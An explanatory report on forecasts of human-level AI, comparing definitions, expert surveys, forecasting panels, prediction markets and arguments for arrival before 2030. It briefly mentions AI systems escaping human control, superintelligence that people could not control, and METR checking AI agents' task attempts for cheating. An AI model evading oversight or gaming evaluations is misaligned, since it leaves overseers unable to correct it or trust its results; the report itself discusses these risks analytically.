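# AI by 2035: optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, and why experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive

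## What counts as human-level AI, and what a forecast says

Human-level AI is a general label for artificial intelligence that can do most or all work as well as people can. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Company leaders, academic researchers and specialist forecasters disagree about when anyone will succeed. Their published dates run from 2027 into the next century, so in 2035 human-level AI could be several years old or still decades away. They also disagree about what would follow. Optimists expect faster progress in science and medicine and a much richer world. Pessimists expect mass unemployment, power held by very few people, or AI systems that people can no longer control.

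Experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive partly because they define it differently. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. But better definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

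### The definitions behind the dates

Most of the commonly cited dates come from a few sources. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, using two definitions of human-level AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines its target in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, defines superintelligence in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Several of these sources use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define it differently.

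| Target | What would count | Physical work? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI (AI Impacts) | Unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | For any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Cheaper than people |
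| AGI, LEAP version (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | No | Five times the human cost |
| General AI (Metaculus) | One system meets four conditions: conversation, exam questions, programming and robotics | One robotics test | None |
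| Full automation of AI research (Planned Obsolescence) | The leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25% | No | None |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None |

The two AI Impacts definitions allow no exceptions. A machine that beat people at everything except fitting pipes would not be HLMI. HLMI also has an older and much looser meaning, which Sarma and colleagues trace to a 2016 survey paper by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In that sense, it means machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person.

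LEAP's definition leaves out robots and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the worker it outperforms. But the system has to beat a very good professional in every desk occupation, so one that surpassed top lawyers and programmers but only matched the average architect would not qualify. LEAP asks its panellists for the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. Experts can be slow to agree, so that year may be later than the year the system arrives.

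The Metaculus conditions are easier to check but less informative. According to Manifold's copy of the question, the first is a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, a conversation by text, image and audio in which human judges try to expose the machine. The others cover questions from many fields of expertise, interview-level programming problems, and robotics. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd objects that these conditions are both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so AI could be able to do remote jobs before it meets them. But they don't test long projects or new scientific insight, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate for when AI will meet the four conditions, rather than reach HLMI, was 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

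Automating AI research is a narrower goal, but possibly the most consequential one, because AI that does AI research might speed up its own improvement. Cotra defines three thresholds. At "adequacy", AI could make at least some progress with no people involved. At "parity", taking away the AI would slow research more than taking away the people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer. Her 25% figure is for a point somewhat beyond parity, and she calls it pretty arbitrary. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

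To illustrate the superintelligence definition, suppose the median professional scores 50 on some scale of skill and the best human scores 100. A superintelligence would have to score 200, beating the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The definition's weakness is that no one has such a scale for most kinds of thinking.

Experts disagree about what counts as human-level AI. When McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, he defined it as a system that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often told him this was a dumb definition and answered a different question. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and around the start of 2026 the commentator Dean Ball argued that one of Anthropic's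 models already met this definition. Cotra disagreed, and in Planned Obsolescence she proposed a milestone that would be harder to weaken: a population of AI systems, with chips, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years.

### How one person can give three dates

A forecaster might expect the full automation of AI research in 2029, LEAP's version of AGI in 2035 and the full automation of labour in 2045. She puts AI research first because the work happens on computers, software can check many of the results, and the companies that would use the AI are the ones building it. LEAP's version of AGI must also handle law, accounting, management and every other desk job, including many where it may take years to learn whether a piece of advice was good. The full automation of labour adds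 nurses, electricians and cooks, so it requires dexterous robots that cost less than human workers. Her dates are consistent, but she could sound like a radical or a sceptic depending on whether only 2029 or only 2045 is quoted as "her AGI forecast".

Cotra's own guesses are also staggered. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects AI to take over the physical work of making chips and electricity only after that.

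In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle estimate was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a 69-year gap that is hard to explain. The survey put the two questions to different respondents, so no individual gave both answers. Todd still finds the gap puzzling, because an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. He suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves, or that they may not have thought carefully. Sarma and colleagues suggest instead that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording does not support this reading, because AI Impacts asked only whether machines "could be built" to do the work. At least some of the gap probably comes from how people react to the question, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

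Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that made it; then firms build it into products and ways of working; then it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Experts also disagree about how long the stages take. American factories began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. In *My AI Opinions*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI actually does half of all knowledge-work jobs. He puts a 25% chance on the gap being shorter than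 three years.

### Medians, distributions and conditions

A forecaster who names a single year is usually giving a median, the year by which she thinks the chance has reached 50%. The median does not show how widely she spreads the probability over other years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not come until after 2085. Those dates are five years before his median and more than fifty years after it. Someone with the same median and a narrower spread would plan quite differently.

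Analysts have to construct these curves from survey answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent to the AI Impacts survey supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The questions also differ in form, with some respondents giving probabilities for fixed years and others giving years for fixed probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

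A conditional forecast, such as LEAP's, applies only if something else happens first. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline gives 2050 without the condition. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and lowers the chance to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, and it is below 20% by 2035. These figures are rough because the published ones are medians of many people's separate answers.

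Other conditions concern politics. Since its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A reader who expects strict regulation could accept every number and still expect later dates. Conditional forecasts can also show which evidence would change a forecaster's mind. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot study on whether AI might soon make six years of progress happen in two. Superforecasters gave this a median chance of 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects.

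### Where the forecasts come from

Forecasters use five main methods:

- **Surveys** put the same questions to a large number of researchers, as AI Impacts did with 2,778 people in 2023.
- **Forecasting panels** such as LEAP return to a chosen group again and again, and platforms such as Metaculus do something similar with whoever turns up.
- **Trend extrapolation** takes a measured quantity, such as the length of software task that AI can complete, and extends its growth to the level that human-level AI would seem to need.
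- **Models of research** use equations for computing power, human effort and AI's own contribution to AI research, and run them many times with different assumptions.
- **Written scenarios** tell one possible future in detail, so that readers can see whether the steps fit together.

None of these has a track record on this question, because human-level AI has not arrived and no one can yet score forecasts of when it will. The models look the most exact, but the AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

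### When it comes, and how it goes

When human-level AI will arrive and whether it will be good are separate questions, although people who expect it soon often fear it. Among LEAP's respondents, the superforecasters had a slightly earlier median year than the experts (2047 against 2050), but more of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (69.8% against 57.5%). Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings for *AI 2027*, the best-known short-timeline scenario. In the first, companies race ahead. The second is more hopeful and starts from roughly the same premises.

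An early date does leave less time for safety research and new laws, but extra time helps only if people use it. Human-level AI that arrived in 2050 could still escape control or keep a dictator in power. Things could also go badly by 2035 without human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues note that AI well short of that level could still be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research.

As of December 2026, AI does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its software. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26%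 by August. People still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, so AI research is not yet fully automated. The leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

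## What surveys say about the chance of human-level AI by 2035

Surveys put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2035 at just under 10% to well over 50%. The lowest figure comes from AI researchers who were asked about automating every occupation. The highest come from people who work on AI safety and from forecasters on Metaculus. None of the organisers published a probability for 2035, so every figure here is an estimate based on the nearest years they did publish.

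### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* are identical to those in the two earlier rounds, so the series is a fairly good record of how researchers' opinions have changed.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the next two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the summer of 2022, they contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. In October 2023, they added four more venues, and 2,778 of the around 20,000 people contacted replied.

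Respondents gave dates for one of two versions of human-level AI. In 2023, 1,714 people answered for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another 774 for the full automation of labour. These are the years by which the pooled answers reach a 50% chance:

| Round | Replies | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
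| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that last period. The four new venues don't seem to explain the jump, because people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers in 2023 as the full sample.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates came forward by one year on average. The shift was small partly because most of the tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates had little room to move. But of the 18 tasks they had also asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later since then.

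AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That forecast is already badly out of date, because AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

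### Smaller groups asked in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the LEAP panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and a lower chance by 2035. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but the superforecasters' dates were slightly earlier.

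The same panellists expect AI to have large effects sooner than those dates suggest. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. The figure for levels 9 and 10 is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but some experts apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

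AI safety specialists gave much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival, estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their answers were unusually close together. Half of them put the 50% mark between 2031 and 2036, and nobody put it after 2045. Several said they gave later dates because physical jobs were included, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

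In that survey, 73% of the 59 respondents gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. The 73% is a share of respondents, not the group's estimate of the chance of AGI. If every respondent had said exactly 50%, the share would have been 100%.

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded the site's forecast as a 25% chance that one AI system would meet Metaculus's four conditions by 2029, and a 50% chance by 2033. By early December, the median had moved to April 2030.

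### Rough figures for 2035

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points rises two percentage points a year, which gives a simple estimate of 26% by 2035. The real curve probably runs a little above this line, since 80,000 Hours puts the 25% point at about 2032. A line from there to 2047 gives 30% by 2035.

LEAP's experts put the chance at 20% by the end of 2039. If it rises in a straight line from zero in mid-2026, it reaches about 14% by the end of 2035. It probably rises more slowly at first, which would make the 2035 figure lower. The pooled chance of full automation of labour doesn't reach 10% until 2037, so it is below 10% at the end of 2035.

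| Who answered, and when | What they were forecasting | Published figures | Rough chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Just under 10% |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists; desk work only | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 | 10–15% |
| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | About 15% |
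| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 26–30% |
| AI safety specialists, February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of jobs | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 | About 60% |
| Metaculus forecasters, December 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 50% by April 2030 | Well over 50% |

Any of these rough readings could be off by several points, but the differences between the rows are much larger than that. The rows do not all describe the same event, so their average would have no clear meaning. For example, the safety specialists could leave out nearly a tenth of all jobs. LEAP's panellists could leave out robots, but they had to allow time for most of the panel to agree.

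In 2022 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which by the same arithmetic implies about 18% by 2035. By October 2023 the figure for 2035 had risen to at least 26%.

### Two nearly identical questions

The first and fourth rows of the table come from the same survey, conducted in the same month. The 69-year gap between their dates can't be a fluke of one sample, because the gap was even larger in earlier rounds.

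Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only respondents who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the full automation question first gave dates for automating four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too.

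The second difference seems more likely to matter. Someone who has just tried to think of the job that will be hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures tasks in general. If so, the answers about full automation may be more carefully considered. But the exercise may also have led some respondents to think of jobs like the priesthood that people would keep for themselves, even though the survey told them to ignore such jobs.

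The word "every" is part of the difficulty. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do certain shares of paid human tasks, rather than every task. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that it could do 99% within 50 years. Since going from 90% to 99% added 25 years to the median forecast, a definition that lets AI miss a tenth of jobs, as the safety specialists' did, could bring a date forward by decades.

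There is no good way to choose between the two AI Impacts dates. A reader who thinks the questions describe the same event and trusts both sets of answers equally could average the two probabilities for 2035 and get a little under 20%. Quoting 2047 alone, as many people do, makes researchers seem more confident in that date than they are.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years.

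In 2023, the answers depended on which form of the question people received. Those who filled in years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while those who filled in probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. A person with a settled view would give matching answers to both forms, and the organisers assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have held the same views on average. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022.

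This difference affects the estimate for 2035 considerably. If both groups had given a 10% chance by 2027, as the pooled answers do, a straight line from there to 50% in 2040 would give about 35% by 2035, while a line to 50% in 2057 would give about 21%. The published date of 2047 blends the two, and nobody knows which form of the question gets closer to what people think.

The evidence that opinion changed between 2022 and 2023 is stronger. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the pooled 2022 answer of 37 years. The shift also appeared among people who had answered the same form of the question in both rounds. Surveys like this one are probably a better guide to which way opinion is moving than to when human-level AI will arrive.

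Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. For example, an area that had covered a quarter of the distance in ten years would need another thirty. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for full automation. This somewhat supports the HLMI date, though the projection covers one area of AI at a time and assumes that progress does not speed up.

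### From thousands of answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers to turn them into a curve. Gamma distributions start at zero and tail off slowly into the distant future. They have only two adjustable parameters, so the fitted curve usually passes near a person's three points rather than through them. The method also assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive, so a researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will has no way to show it. LEAP, by contrast, asked its panellists separately whether AGI would come before 2100.

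They then average the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%, not the date that the typical respondent gave.

Using the mean of researchers' estimates instead of the median can change the answer for 2035 a lot. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 70%, 15% and 5%, the mean is 30% and the median is 15%. For near-term dates, a few people who are confident that AI is coming soon pull the mean up, and nobody can pull it down by as much, because a probability can't go below zero. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so some of the difference between LEAP's 10–15% and the researchers' 26–30% may come from how the estimates were pooled, though the definitions differ too.

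Two survey results from 2023 seem inconsistent. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet the pooled answers gave a 10% chance that AI could do everything by 2027, which would include AI research. The AI researcher figures are medians, while the 2027 figure comes from a mean. The question about AI researchers also went to the group that was about to be asked about full automation, and that group gave later dates across the board.

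Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 curve has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one only because more people replied. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what the average researcher thinks, but the researchers disagreed with each other as widely as before.

### Who replies

People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it, attend meetings about it and answer surveys about it, which can skew survey results towards earlier dates. An early example is the survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Their 170 respondents gave HLMI, in its older and looser sense, a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 39% by 2035, which is higher than the estimate from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed ten years later. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017)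 points out that only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and that researchers who specialised in AGI had been the most eager to respond.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured the effect by asking the same questions at ICML and IJCAI, which are general AI conferences, and at HLAI, which was about human-level AI. Respondents at HLAI expected every milestone sooner and were more certain about their forecasts.

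This problem is severe in the February 2026 survey of safety specialists. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and so is unlikely to be invited to a summit on the subject. The organisers say that their respondents are self-selected. The narrow range of dates may be another sign of this, because people who read the same essays and go to the same meetings do not forecast independently. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 59 separate judgements would be, though they could still be right, since they have thought about the question for longer than almost anyone else.

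80,000 Hours suspects Metaculus of a milder version of the same bias, because its forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. Its comparison of two groups with excellent records suggests how much such interest can matter. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's four conditions. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030 under the same conditions. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts probably explains part of the difference, since Samotsvety's own dates had also been later in 2022.

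AI Impacts tries harder than most to avoid such effects. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the organisers contact every author they can find at the chosen venues, pay respondents about $50 and send repeated reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Even so, 15% of the people they contacted took part in 2023, and 17% in 2022. Grace thinks this is normal for a survey of its size, and cites a similar survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate.

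A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who don't reply have different opinions from those who do. Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when AI will be smarter than people, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have made up much of the sample. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner. With full participation, the HLMI date might therefore have been somewhat earlier than 2047.

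Forecasts differ widely by region, and the difference is hard to explain. In 2016, respondents who went to university in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who went in North America expected it in 74, although both groups published at the same conferences and presumably read the same papers. A difference in the same direction appeared in 2022 and 2023. If where people went to university can move their forecasts by decades, then much of a survey's result probably reflects background and temperament rather than evidence about AI.

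### How quickly a survey goes out of date

One of the LEAP panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 was nearly reached while the survey was still open. It concerned the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

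Panellists who answered in April might have given different dates for AGI a month later, but it is hard to say how different. One fast result need not change a forecast for 2050, especially for someone who thinks software is the easy part. Between LEAP's first wave in mid-2025 and this one, 74% of the panellists who answered both times moved their rating of AI's impact by no more than one level on the Richter scale. Superforecasters moved their ratings by an average of 0.39 levels, compared with 0.20 for experts.

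Large academic surveys also take a long time to publish. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026, the most recent large survey available to them was from October 2023. They compared its median of 2047 with prediction markets and computing-based models whose central dates fell in the 2030s. The December 2024 results appeared five months after that review. Some of the disagreement in 2026 between AI researchers and other forecasters therefore comes from comparing researchers' 2023 answers with others' 2026 forecasts.

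It is tempting to correct for this by assuming that any old survey would now give an earlier date. That is probably right for the 2023 survey, but the Metaculus forecast shows that opinion can also move the other way:

| When | Metaculus median for its four conditions |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away |
| 2023 | 2039 |
| 2025 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 |

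The median moved two years later during 2025 and then about three years earlier during 2026. A forecast that changes this much in ten months can't be very precise about 2035, although frequent updates at least reflect new evidence.

### Are these just guesses?

The most common complaint about the AI Impacts surveys is that the respondents haven't worked out their answers. They are busy and answer a long list of questions in about 15 minutes, and most of them study a particular kind of algorithm, not the progress of the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* discusses the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". 80,000 Hours adds that publishing AI papers and forecasting AI progress take different skills.

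Grace's figure of 7.6% helps to show that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that more than nine in ten respondents had not thought extensively about the question they were answering.

AI Impacts makes two main points in reply. One is that researchers' guesses are informative even if they are poor forecasts, because they show what people in the field believe. Grace gives the example of extinction. Many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the surveys showed that some researchers were. Similarly, the survey disproves the claim that no serious scientist expects human-level AI within ten or fifteen years.

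The other point is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides not to prepare for human-level AI by 2035 is guessing that it won't arrive by then, even if no one has written down a probability. Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model where one exists. Without one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

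Both points are good reasons to run the survey, but they give little reason to believe its 2047 estimate. Grace and colleagues do offer one, which is that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. This works when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors cancel out. It doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction, and the experiments inside the survey suggest that they do. Changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. Surveying more researchers would not have shown which version of the question to trust.

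## The case for human-level AI before 2030

The people with the earliest dates mostly don't rely on surveys. They have an argument, which goes like this:

1. AI has become more capable year after year, as companies have trained it with more computing power and better methods.
2. The best models can now complete technical tasks that would take a skilled person days.
3. AI research consists largely of such tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
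4. AI will therefore soon do that research itself, and do it faster than people.
5. Faster research will then supply whatever abilities AI still lacks, including those it needs for other jobs.

One can accept only part of this case. In November 2026, Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence (*Updates from METR report*, 2026).

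In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends the later steps. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many measures of success that a computer can check. In the first stage of training, for instance, a language model learns to predict text, and researchers can score it exactly on text it hasn't seen. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, studied what improved this stage between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the gain than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, which takes no expertise in other fields.

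New learning methods also tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Patel therefore expects AI that excels at machine-learning research to improve AI in general. He imagines as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. His view depends heavily on that year's progress, because he thinks today's AI is worse than people at almost everything.

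Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that sceptics have often named a barrier that would stop current methods, and that each time AI has got past it within a couple of years (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks the best remaining candidate is data inefficiency, meaning that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing. But he expects this to matter less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. The sceptics' record is a good reason to doubt the next confident claim that AI is about to stall. But it doesn't show how long the next barrier will last, and a delay of two or three years would be enough to move human-level AI past 2030.

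### What its holders predict

Most of the forecasts below date from November 2026. Early that month, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been earlier (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He also sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher in the same conversation, puts that chance at 10–20%.

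Kokotajlo's colleagues now largely agree with him. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast AI development on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows it much. They all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

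Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Even on his forecast, superintelligence probably won't exist by November 2027.

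Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast |
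|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI that does all AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, with no major slowdown |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 33% by November 2027, with no slowdown |
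| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Company leaders have made similar predictions for longer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by spring 2030. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive had said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. The three may not have meant the same thing by AGI. They know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also raise money on the promise of what AI will become. Their companies now expect AI agents to be developing their own successors between 2027 and 2028, which is consistent with the earlier predictions.

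The AI Futures Project explains how it reached its forecast in more detail than anyone else in the table. One method extrapolates the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gives February 2027.

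The methods that produced these similar dates are not independent. Several depend on figures from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR has misjudged the speed-up at Anthropic, several of the dates are wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

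### How METR measures a time horizon

People who expect human-level AI before 2030 usually turn to METR's time horizons for evidence that goes back further than one company's last few months. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the attempts for cheating.

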